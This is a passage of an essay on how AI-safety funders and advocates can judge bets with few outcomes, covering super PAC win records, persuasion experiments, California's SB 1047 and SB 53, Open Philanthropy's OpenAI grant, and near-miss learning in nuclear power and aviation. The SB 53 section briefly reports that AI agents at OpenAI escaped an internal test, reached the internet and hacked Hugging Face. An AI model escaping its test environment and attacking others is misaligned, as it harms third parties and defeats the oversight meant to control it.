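Adjusting a win record for forecasts can also hide a group's effect, because forecasters may take large advertising campaigns into account. If a group's money raises a candidate's chance from 50% to 55% and the forecast already includes this, the expected number of wins rises with the actual number. The group's adjusted record would look average even though it was causing one extra win in every 20 races.

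No group can learn its effect on elections from its own win record. A researcher has to compare races where the group spent with similar races where it didn't. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in the win rate from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560 races of each kind. White's tracker lists 16 competitive general-election races that crypto and AI super PACs entered in 2026. At that rate, these groups together would need about 195 years to enter 1,560 races, and that estimate doesn't account for national swings.

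Waiting for more results wouldn't be enough, because groups choose their races. They may avoid candidates who look weak, which makes their spending look more effective than it is, or rush money to allies who are slipping, which makes it look less effective. Only something close to random assignment removes both problems. A group with 20 equally attractive races and money for ten could choose the ten by lot, but 20 races would still be a small sample.

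### Borrowing from larger samples

Field experiments get around the shortage of races by randomizing voters. A campaign picks at random which households get a visit, a phone call or a leaflet, and researchers later survey people who were contacted and people who weren't. One race can then supply thousands of observations, and the national swing affects both groups equally.

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on vote choice in general elections was zero. They found persuasion in two rare situations. In one, a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify persuadable voters. In the other, the campaign contacted people long before election day and researchers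 measured the effect immediately, but that effect faded.

An effect too small for most experiments to detect could still matter in a very close race. If the typical forecast error is eight points, adding one point to a tied candidate's margin raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. Gaining that point takes one voter in 200 switching sides. So campaign contact may still be worthwhile, but the experiments are a strong reason to doubt a consultant who promises to add five points.

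Most super PAC money pays for advertising, and the evidence that advertising works is a little more encouraging. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 randomized experiments on ads from the 2016 presidential campaign, with about 34,000 participants. Seeing an ad moved vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Effects were small whatever the message, sender or audience. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) studied television advertising in elections from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighboring counties in different media markets, and found that ads mattered much more in races below the presidential level, probably because voters know less about those candidates.

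Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analyzed a complete archive of 146 experiments in which campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. Some ads persuaded more than others, but common theories about what makes an ad work were poor at predicting which ones. A safety group can likewise test its ads on a few thousand people before it buys airtime, since it can't find out from election results whether they work.

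These studies are most useful for setting the starting odds, which a group's own results will barely change. To justify a $2 million House campaign, the seat has to be worth more than $40 million to the group if the campaign raises the chance of winning by five percentage points, and more than $200 million if it raises the chance by one. A group that assumes five points should explain why it expects to do so much better than most campaigns in the experiments.

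The evidence is weakest for primaries, where AI groups spent most of their money. In a general election, most voters choose the candidate of their usual party, and an ad has to overcome that. In a primary, the candidates share a party label, and many voters have never heard of them. Kalla and Broockman found signs that contact persuades people in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, but far fewer experiments cover those. It would be a mistake to assume either that the estimate of zero from general elections applies to a House primary or that the effect there is large.

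The experiments are also limited because they mostly measure the effect of one more visit or advertisement, while a super PAC's arrival can change the whole race. The other side may use it to raise money, newspapers may write about who is paying, and rival donors may join in. Randomizing households within a district can't capture these effects, because everyone in the district is exposed to them.

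### A reputation for winning

Fairshake could reply that its 92% win rate is useful even if its money didn't cause a single win. It may want legislators to believe that they will lose their seats if they oppose the crypto industry, and a high win rate makes that easier to believe. In 2024 the crypto executive Brian Armstrong said, in a remark that White quotes, that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". White thinks that much of Fairshake's leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of it.

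This is a serious argument because many more legislators watch these contests than are targeted in them. Suppose a legislator thinks that sponsoring an AI bill brings a 10% chance of a super PAC attack, and that an attack would lower the chance of reelection by five percentage points. The expected loss from sponsoring is half a point, which few legislators would notice. If a string of famous victories convinces the legislator that an attack would lower the chance by 30 points, the expected loss is three points, and dropping the bill starts to look prudent. If hundreds of legislators make the same calculation, the reputation may be worth more than any of the seats.

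CNBC describes the AI groups as following the playbook that Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, used in 2024. A major stablecoin bill later became law, and a second crypto bill made significant progress. But the 2024 election also produced a president and a Congress friendlier to crypto, so the law is only weak evidence that fear of Fairshake changed lawmakers' votes.

Deterrence also helps explain why a group would avoid close races. A loss in a famous contest damages the group's reputation, while a win in a safe seat adds a little to it at low cost. But legislators and their staff can read race ratings too, so they are likely to discount 74 wins by favorites and pay attention to the loss in Ohio.

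The day after the midterms, Hashim judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. He also expected members of Congress to fear industry super PACs less, because those groups had done badly while pro-safety ones had won big. Both can be true, since a reputation depends on the results people see, whatever caused them. This means the safety side's new reputation came largely from a Democratic wave. Donors who pay to strengthen it should expect it to weaken after a Republican year in which the same tactics fail.

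A group that wants deterrence should say so before the election and name the legislators it expects to act differently. Deterrence is hard to measure, but it produces more data than elections do. Congress has 535 voting members and the states have more than 7,000 legislators, who decide every year which bills to sponsor, amend or drop. Researchers could check whether sponsors of AI bills retreated after an attack on a colleague, and whether those in competitive primaries retreated more than those in safe ones. Public opinion on AI is changing at the same time, so the comparison group matters as much here as for votes.

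Publishing the raw win rate may make sense for a group trying to impress legislators. Its donors, who are deciding whether to fund another round, need the list of races with the odds the group wrote down before each one.

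## Bills, grants and lab engagements whose results stay in dispute

Unlike most election results, the consequences of a bill, a grant or an effort to influence an AI company can keep changing for years, and several groups may claim credit for them. Anyone who wants to learn from such a bet has to decide when to stop counting consequences and how to divide the credit or blame, and counting wins more carefully doesn't settle either question.

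### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors every year, and keep the ability to shut the model down. Brice (2024) reported in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the bill's prospects prompted intense lobbying by the tech industry. The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

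In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill looked only at the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He also objected that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. But he agreed with Wiener that the state can't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that California may have to act without Congress.

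Newsom convened a working group of AI experts, who recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains that under this approach AI companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks their claims. In July 2025 Wiener expanded another bill, SB 53, to follow the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

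SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It doesn't require audits or a shutdown capability. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after industry lobbying.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from an internal test, reached the internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face. A state official told legislators that the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law covers a limited set of incidents that happen outside an evaluation.

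California has since passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither forces a developer to undergo an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). On November 18, Newsom's administration recommended going further, with mandatory safety standards, independent testing, and state power to order an emergency shutdown (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are still only recommendations. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, and according to the Carnegie report, SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in both states.

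### When to close the books

The verdict on the SB 1047 campaign depends on when someone asks for it.

| Date of review | Latest event | Likely verdict on the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Early September 2024 | Both chambers have passed the bill | Success |
| October 2024 | Newsom has vetoed it | Failure |
| October 2025 | Newsom has signed SB 53 | Partial success, a year late |
| August 2026 | The OpenAI attack falls outside SB 53 | The veto cost more than it seemed |
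| December 2026 | The administration recommends audits and shutdown powers | Groundwork for a stronger law, if one passes |

None of these events changes what Wiener and his allies knew in early 2024, so the quality of their decision is the same in every row. Later events can only change the estimate of whether the strategy works.

Choosing the review date after seeing the results weakens the evidence. Suppose a good campaign looks successful at any given review 50% of the time, and a poor one 30% of the time. If the date was fixed in advance, a success has a likelihood ratio of 1.67, which raises 50% confidence that the campaign is good to 63%. If a supporter can instead pick the best of four independent reviews, a good campaign will look successful at least once 94% of the time, and a poor one 76% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.23, and confidence should rise only to 55%. Real reviews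 of one campaign aren't independent, so the effect is usually smaller. A critic who picks the worst date weakens the evidence of failure in the same way.

Teles and Schmitt (2011), in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, recommend that funders use the longest feasible time horizon, because the political fight continues after a bill becomes law. US airline deregulation survived strong early opposition, while the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which looked momentous when it passed, was gradually undone. A funder who evaluated each law when it was signed would have counted both as successes.

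The longer evaluators wait to judge a decision, the more other causes affect the outcome. By November 2026, California's policy reflected the OpenAI attack and a second group of expert advisers, as well as anything Wiener did in 2024.

A donor who has to decide in January 2025 whether to renew a grant needs a review by then, even if the results are still in dispute. That review should give a provisional verdict and set dates for later reviews. These should also count the harm from delay. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by "about two years", and losing that time matters even if California eventually passes everything in the bill.

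### Three readings of the first campaign

On the day of the veto, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's three co-sponsors, called it a failure that showed the power of the tech industry. By 2026, Wiener, Alex Bores and Nathan Calvin, whose former organization also co-sponsored the bill, were all calling the veto a mistake. They were judging Newsom's decision, and a well-run campaign can lose because a governor decides badly.

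It is also partly a judgment by results, because the OpenAI attack prompted it. But Wiener and Calvin had argued in 2024 that the risks were real and growing, so they weren't relying only on hindsight. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight members of Congress who had urged Newsom to reconsider the bill, told Mission Local they had no regrets. Khanna's reason was that regulation should be federal, and the attack doesn't affect that argument.

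A more favorable reading is that the campaign laid the groundwork for SB 53. Wiener offered it within hours of his defeat in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, which calls the veto a setback but says the debate had "dramatically advanced" AI safety internationally. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, the third co-sponsor, said the bill had energized young people across the country. Advocates have a strong incentive to say such things to donors after a loss, so these statements are weak evidence for the favorable reading, and SB 53 itself is much better evidence.

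The least favorable reading is that the campaign provoked an organized opposition that safety groups now have to fight everywhere. Brice's report of intense lobbying is consistent with the start of such an opposition, and the launch of Leading the Future in 2025 could be its continuation. Teles and Schmitt describe how early successes may mobilize opponents and make later change harder. But the industry had another reason to organize, which was the apparent success of Fairshake, a super PAC, in the 2024 elections.

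| Reading | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Newsom's staff would have accepted a narrower bill in 2024, and the sponsors could have known | Newsom would have vetoed any binding AI safety bill that year |
| Groundwork | Officials created the working group because of SB 1047 | Plans for the group, or for a transparency law, predate the bill |
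| Cause of organized opposition | Donors' messages from 2024 and 2025 give SB 1047 as their reason for organizing | Donors planned a super PAC before the bill, or cite only Fairshake's example |

The readings can all be partly true, since one campaign could have both led to a law and made an enemy. On the first row, Wiener complained that the governor's office hadn't shared its criticisms with him while the bill could still be amended. If so, the sponsors may not have been able to find out what Newsom would sign.

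Newsom's stated reasons don't settle the matter either. He faulted SB 1047 for focusing on the largest models, but later signed SB 53, which is aimed at the largest companies. His experts may have changed his mind, or he may have objected more to the audits, liability and shutdown rules that SB 53 left out. A group that took the veto message literally and drafted a bill covering small developers could have drawn the wrong lesson.

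### Dividing the credit

Suppose a bill passes only if all three of its sponsors work for it. Each can truthfully tell its donors that the bill would have died without it, so together they can claim 300% of the credit. If all three work for the bill but any two would have been enough, none of them made a difference by itself. Their individual counterfactual effects then add up to zero, even though the bill passed because of their combined work.

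Counterfactual effect is still the right measure for a donor deciding whether to fund one more group while the others carry on, but it can't be added up across groups. Shapley values, which come from game theory, can be added up. A group's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it joins the campaign, taken over every order in which the groups could have joined. In both of these examples, each sponsor gets one-third.

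Using it on a real law requires knowing what every possible combination of groups would have achieved. Nobody knows that for SB 53, and the list of contributors would have to include Newsom's experts and perhaps the companies that accepted the weaker text. Teles and Schmitt say that no successful advocacy effort is the work of a single organization. A group's claim to sole credit is therefore a reason to trust it less.

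### Testing a causal story

Process tracing is a method for studying causes within a single case. The researcher breaks a causal story into steps, works out what evidence each step should have left behind, and looks for it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera popularized names for the main kinds of test. In a hoop test, the researcher looks for evidence that must exist if the story is true. Not finding it nearly rules the story out, while finding it supports the story only a little. In a smoking-gun test, the researcher looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain if the story were false. Finding it nearly proves the story, but not finding it means little, because most true stories leave no such evidence.

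Both tests are applications of Bayes' rule. The table uses illustrative probabilities and starts from 50% confidence.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the story is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence if the evidence turns up | Confidence if a search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

The claim that the SB 1047 campaign led to SB 53 can be checked with a hoop test. On this account, the campaign forced Newsom to offer an alternative, he convened experts to produce one, and Wiener turned their report into a bill Newsom could sign. If so, the expert group should date from the fight over SB 1047, and SB 53 should follow its advice. The claim passes both parts of the test. Wiener already mentioned the governor's working group in his statement on the day of the veto. In July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill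 Into Landmark Transparency Measure* said that the new provisions drew on the group's recommendations.

A rival story predicts much of the same evidence. Newsom might have asked experts for advice even without SB 1047, since he said in his veto message that state agencies were already studying AI risks under an executive order from September 2023, months before the bill existed. Wiener would then have had good reason to borrow from the experts' report, because a governor finds it awkward to veto the advice of his own experts. With the numbers in the table, passing the hoop test raises confidence in the groundwork story from 50% to 61%. A second press release from September 2025, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, repeats that SB 53 enacts the group's recommendations, but it comes from the same office, so it shouldn't raise confidence again.

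A smoking gun might be a memo in which the governor's staff proposed the group as a substitute for signing SB 1047. Finding one would raise confidence from 61% to 97%. A thorough search of the files that found nothing should lower it to 56%. If nobody has searched, the lack of a memo isn't evidence. Advocates who want a fair hearing later should keep their own records of who asked for which change and when.

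### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Lab engagement is harder to trace because most of it happens in private meetings. Open Philanthropy (2017) published unusually detailed reasons for its grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member.

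Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organizations that best combined advanced research, top talent and an explicit aim of building transformative AI, and wanted to be close to at least one of them. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on alignment and future policy problems. In line with its hits-based approach, Open Philanthropy was willing to "invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact".

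It also wrote down questions to answer later: whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and whether the two organizations still agreed about risk. It planned informal yearly reviews and a deeper review after three years. That was good practice, but the questions had no predictions attached, so almost any answer could have counted as acceptable.

People judging the value of a seat on OpenAI's board could have reached very different conclusions in 2018, 2021 or late 2023. OpenAI listed Karnofsky as a board member in 2018. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Several senior staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, the year Karnofsky gave up his seat. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In November 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

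In the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reread messages from the time and debriefed Karnofsky defends the grant. The commenter says that Karnofsky made room for safety concerns and pushed other leaders to spend time on them, but admits that influence on a board is hard to prove. As for harm, the commenter puts the probability that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%", and thinks it would most likely have run short of money sooner and become a for-profit earlier.

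Another participant replied that money can matter even to a lab that would have existed anyway. The participant compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, where perhaps one ball in 100 is a winner. The effect of a $30 million grant then depends on how much other money OpenAI had. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges, which would have made a win almost certain already, so the grant would have added almost nothing. But TechCrunch later reported that OpenAI had received only about $133 million in donations. If $103 million of that came from others, the grant raised the chance of a winning draw from 64.5% to 73.7%.

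The defender called the urn a bad analogy, because a lab can raise money on smaller milestones and at a lower valuation. That seems right about fundraising, and it makes the grant less decisive than the analogy implies, but it doesn't show that the grant had no effect.

### What critics could have known in 2017

Some objections to Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI don't depend on later events. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted the grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that it also gave OpenAI a safety-minded funder's public endorsement. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

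| Criticism | Could someone have made it in 2017? |
|---|---|
| The grant was far larger than the funder's other AI safety grants | Yes, and Hoffman did |
| It lent OpenAI credibility on safety | Yes, and Hoffman did |
| The people involved were too close to judge it well | Yes, from the funder's own disclosure |
| It supplied over a fifth of OpenAI's donations | Partly, by asking how much of the pledged money had arrived |
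| OpenAI turned commercial and helped start a race | Only as a risk |
| The board couldn't hold on to its decision to fire Altman | Only as a risk |

In its published case for the grant, Open Philanthropy never weighed the harm the grant could do by speeding up AI or making OpenAI look safer than it was, and this is the case's biggest gap. In an essay on hits-based giving the year before, it had told grantmakers to estimate how much damage a misguided project could cause. It also mentioned in the grant write-up an early disagreement with OpenAI over how widely to share AI, so it knew that the lab's approach might be dangerous. It may have weighed the harm privately, since it said that it couldn't communicate its full thinking. But on the public evidence, it is fair to criticize the decision for this omission, and it would be just as fair if OpenAI had turned out to be very cautious.

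The later race doesn't show that the grant was a bad bet. The case for having a safety advocate inside a leading lab was reasonable, and Open Philanthropy correctly predicted that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important. A critic who judges the decision by the race that followed would also have to count that correct prediction as proof it was good.

### The 2026 retrospectives

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in 2026 that the people trying to make AI safe had become one of the biggest forces pushing it forward. He judges them largely by results, citing the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, both founded in the name of safety, and the role of safety researchers in scaling up language models.

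Ngo also criticizes how people decided. In Ngo's account, Karnofsky heard the argument for AI risk in 2007 from the group that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but discounted it for years because MIRI lacked prestigious endorsements. Once prestigious people accepted the argument, Open Philanthropy gave most of its money to prestigious institutions. In 2017 MIRI got $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. A reviewer could test this criticism by comparing the reasons given for each grant without knowing what became of the recipients.

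Wei Dai, an early writer on AI risk, replied that MIRI was also bad at strategy. For years it had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and a larger grant in 2016 might have paid for that. Ngo questioned whether MIRI still had the plan by then and said the plan would have failed gracefully, because MIRI meant to solve the theory first. They disagree about the rejected option, which usually gets less scrutiny than the chosen one. Critics of a grant have to judge the alternative, like the grant itself, by what was knowable at the time, including how it could have gone wrong.

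Another reply offered a simpler explanation for the bad result, which was that making AI more capable was much easier than making it safe, and that drawing attention to powerful AI was bound to tempt some people to build it. If every available strategy would have led to roughly the same place, the result is weak evidence of whether anyone chose badly. To answer this, a critic would have to name a specific alternative that people could have identified at the time and give a reason to think it would have done better.

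Ngo rejects part of the framework behind that reply. If two groups take part in something harmful and either could have done it alone, Ngo holds both responsible, although neither made a difference. Likewise, no single sponsor made the difference for the bill that had one more than it needed. Ngo's objection to excusing every participant is sensible, but it concerns responsibility. A funder deciding where to send its next $30 million still has to estimate what the money will change.

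The journalist Dylan Matthews judged the same period much more favorably. In 2015 Matthews warned in Vox that worry about AI was distracting effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, from helping the poor. Matthews, who now works for Coefficient Giving, wrote in 2026 that the warning had been plainly wrong and that the people who bet their careers on AI had won that bet.

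Matthews and Ngo measure success differently in their retrospectives. Matthews looks at how important AI became and how much influence these people gained over it, while Ngo asks whether the world is safer. One respondent to Matthews made the same distinction, agreeing that the safety community had been right about the speed of AI progress but doubting that the community had reduced the danger. Matthews and Ngo nearly agree about method. Matthews had assumed that mainstream institutions would be responding if the threat were real, which is close to the mistake Ngo sees in Karnofsky. This lesson about relying on prestige is more useful to a funder than either verdict on the results.

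### Judging the advocate instead of the campaign

Teles and Schmitt think funders should mostly evaluate the organizations that run campaigns instead of single campaigns. They compare two long, well-funded American efforts that used similar strategies. Health care reform became law in 2010, while a bill to limit carbon emissions never reached the Senate floor. They write that the difference may have been "dumb luck" rather than better work by the health campaign.

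They also doubt that anyone can learn best practices from a win, because opponents adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls, for example, worked only until everyone did it. They therefore advise funders to look for what they call strategic capacity, the ability to read a changing situation, understand the opposition and adjust. They also recommend spreading money over many approaches, judging the portfolio as a whole, and hiring evaluators who know the politics well enough to judge an organization's core work directly. In Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, an interview about the essay, Teles compares politics to a revolver with 20,000 chambers, where preparation supplies the bullet but when it fires is mostly chance.

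By this standard, Wiener's conduct after the veto is better evidence of his skill than the veto itself. Within a year he returned with a bill based on the work of the governor's own experts, and it passed. But the same facts fit a less flattering account, in which he gave up the audits and shutdown rules to get a signature. An evaluator has to know which concessions were necessary, which requires the close political knowledge Teles and Schmitt ask for.

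In comments on the Stanford Social Innovation Review's website, professional evaluators objected that their field already had suitable tools. David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute said that evaluators can help advocates state their assumptions about how change will happen and then find out which were wrong. Teles and Schmitt answered that one popular tool let evaluators choose from 43 activities and outcomes, so it hid their judgment instead of replacing it. Both points can be right, because an assumption written down early is useful even if choosing it took judgment.

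The main weakness of judging the advocate is that a reputation also reflects luck. Suppose 20 groups are equally skilled and each wins 40% of its contests. After ten contests each, there is a 68% chance that at least one group has won seven or more, and a 61% chance that at least one has won at most one. Donors would wrongly conclude that these groups differ in skill. At one or two contests a year, even these misleading records would take five to ten years to accumulate.

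Waiting longer helps only if luck evens out. An early win can bring a group more money, better staff and easier access to legislators, all of which make the next win more likely. After a decade the lucky group may be more effective, but a donor who credits its founders' judgment and hires them to start something new could be disappointed.

Asking a group's peers about it doesn't fix this. Teles and Schmitt consider a group's standing among its peers the most important thing to know and the hardest to learn, because rivals are too harsh, friends are too generous, and every advocate has a reason to exaggerate. Peers also watch the same results, so if ten of them admire a group because of one famous victory, the donor still has evidence of only one victory. Questions about the group's conduct work better, such as whether its vote counts were accurate, whether it warned allies about bad news,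 and whether it changed course before a defeat or only after. Asking these questions before the result is known also keeps the result from influencing the answers.

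## How other fields learn from few outcomes

One campaign can provide several observations, such as whether a group's vote counts were accurate and whether it warned its allies early. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two strategies that organizations use to learn from very few events. They can experience each event more richly, by recording more of what happened and interpreting it in more than one way. They can also simulate experience, by studying events that nearly happened and histories that could have happened.

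After a bill fails, a group following the first strategy would record when each legislator changed position, how far off its own vote count was each week, and what each amendment gained or lost. A group following the second would ask what would have happened if one wavering committee member had voted the other way.

Neither strategy makes one campaign as informative as ten. Suppose ten people each estimate how much an advertisement helped, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 because they all watched the same race and read the same news. The average of n such estimates is about as precise as the average of n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × 0.8] independent ones, which for ten people is about 1.2. The extra observers help much more if they saw different things, such as the whip's count, the donor calls and the opponent's advertising.

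March and colleagues also warn that organizations have to balance agreeing on an interpretation against getting it right. A coalition that leaves its review meeting convinced that tech money killed its bill has a shared story, which helps keep it together. But the meeting would probably have produced a shared story whether or not it was true. The organizational theorists Argyris and Schon similarly point out that an organization can change how it works because of a false lesson. One check is to ask what else should be true if the story is right. If tech money killed the bill, most of the legislators who switched should be ones the industry lobbied or funded.

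Several fields have developed more systematic versions of these strategies, usually because waiting for more results would have taken too long or killed people.

### Nuclear power: calculating how close an incident came

The last core-damage accident at a US commercial reactor happened at Three Mile Island in 1979. A regulator who counted only accidents would have recorded zero every year since, whether the plants were getting safer or more dangerous.

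The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead estimates how close each incident came to damaging a reactor's core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces this work to a 1978 review, which urged the agency to learn more from operating records, and to an inquiry after Three Mile Island that reached the same conclusion. The method has four steps:

1. Plants report certain failures to the NRC. A contractor screens the reports, recently 100 to 200 a year, and drops about 85% of them.
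2. An analyst takes the risk model for that plant, which maps the ways an accident could develop and gives each safety system a probability of failing.
3. The analyst marks whatever broke in the incident as failed, leaves other equipment at its usual odds, and calculates the chance that core damage would have followed.
4. A second analyst and a manager check the work. If the chance is high enough for the incident to count as a precursor, usually at least one in a million, the plant's owner also gets 30 days to comment.

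Suppose a plant has two backup generators, each of which independently fails in 2% of power cuts. Both will fail in 0.04% of them. If one is already broken when the power goes out, the chance of having no generator is 2%, or 50 times higher. This calculation shows the added risk even if the other generator works, as it probably will, and the outcome looks the same as in an ordinary power cut.

On August 10, 2020, a windstorm cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. Both emergency generators started, and the core was not damaged. *Final ASP Analysis* (Hunter, 2021) put the chance of core damage at 8 in 10,000. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *IN 2021-03* (2021), the main danger was that both generators would fail along with two systems for pumping water into the reactor. A review that looked only for bad results or broken rules would have found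 nothing, because the plant's emergency systems kept working and the NRC found no violations.

The estimate depends heavily on the model, and one assumption changed it about tenfold. In *Fukushima 10 years later*, the anti-nuclear campaign group Beyond Nuclear quotes the physicist Edwin Lyman, who noted that the figure was nearly 1% if backup equipment known as FLEX was not counted. Beyond Nuclear also says that the NRC at first declined to take a closer look, and took one only after a staff member dissented.

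The NRC's list of the most serious precursors offers a rough check on the method. Between January 1974 and the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the probabilities on the list add up to about 0.9, so the method implies about one core-damage accident in that period, and there was one. This is weak support, because analysts made the calculations after the accident, and a single accident would also be unsurprising if the true sum were 0.3 or 2. But it is more than anyone could have learned by counting core-damage accidents in the five years before Three Mile Island, when there were none.

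Two incidents account for more than three-quarters of that sum: a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975, with a 40% chance of core damage, and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in 1978, with a 30% chance. Risk has remained concentrated in a few incidents, so a simple count would consist mostly of incidents that added little risk. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, two of which accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

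The 74 precursors are the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began, and Hunter takes the lack of a rising trend as a sign that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight are working. Hunter may be right, but a statistical test could easily miss a real increase when two events dominate the total risk. Emergency generator failures produced 16 precursors in the last three years of the period, which ties the record.

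The best-known failure to learn from a precursor predates the program. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Eighteen months later, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the operators didn't realize it was letting out the reactor's cooling water. A weakness of the program itself is that its models can't calculate the risk from hazards they leave out. The plant models didn't all include earthquakes until the end of 2017, and most still don't include fires inside the plant, although the most dangerous precursor on the list was a fire. Analysts have to judge those risks separately.

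An advocacy group could analyze the short-lived deal between Senators Cruz and Blackburn on a moratorium on state AI laws in this way. Suppose that on June 29, 2025, the day of the deal, the group's staff saw a 60% chance that the deal would survive, a 70% chance that the Senate would then keep the moratorium, and an 80% chance that the House would then accept it. By those estimates, the moratorium had a 34% chance of becoming law, much higher than one would guess from the final vote of 99 to 1.

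Those three percentages are guesses, though, and nobody can check them the way an engineer can check how often a type of pump fails to start. The list of barriers is more useful than the final figure because it would have shown the group on June 29 that its protection depended largely on one senator, which is a reason to build support elsewhere before the next attempt.

### Aviation: getting people to report near misses

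In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at TWA.

NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA accounts of things that went wrong. Analysts read each account, alert the FAA or the airline if the danger looks urgent, remove details that could identify the reporter, and add the account to a public database. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. NASA is a good recipient because it can't fine pilots or take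 away their licenses.

Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so we can't tell from the trend how much the reports contributed. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether airlines learn from near misses, using US data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear warning of danger.

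It can be hard to tell what a near miss means. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports that near collisions were 31% more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis. But its own figures, 21 in 253,360 aircraft interactions at Atlanta and six in 64,607 at Minneapolis, give Atlanta a slightly lower rate. Even a correct comparison wouldn't show whether an airport with more close calls is more dangerous or just better at handling aircraft that are close together, a question the researchers raise in the article. Answering it requires knowing whether each pair of aircraft missed by luck or because a safeguard worked, such as a controller noticing the problem and turning one of them.

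People usually treat a near miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a space project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss that ended well by luck. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one and much higher than the one who failed.

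In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants whether to keep driving a Mars rover in dangerous conditions. Everyone saw the same data on how often the rover would fail, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to keep driving. Surviving can be evidence of safety when the risk is unknown. For example, if the chance of disaster per trip is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, three safe trips should raise confidence in the lower figure from 50% to 57%. But the participants already knew the failure rate, so earlier good luck gave them little reason to feel safer.

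The wording used to describe a near miss can reverse its effect on how people prepare. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people prepared less for hazards such as hurricanes when they saw a past near miss as a disaster that didn't occur, and more when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The first interpretation seems more common. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety specialists, says that people find near misses reassuring much more often than alarming, and that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating them as warnings.

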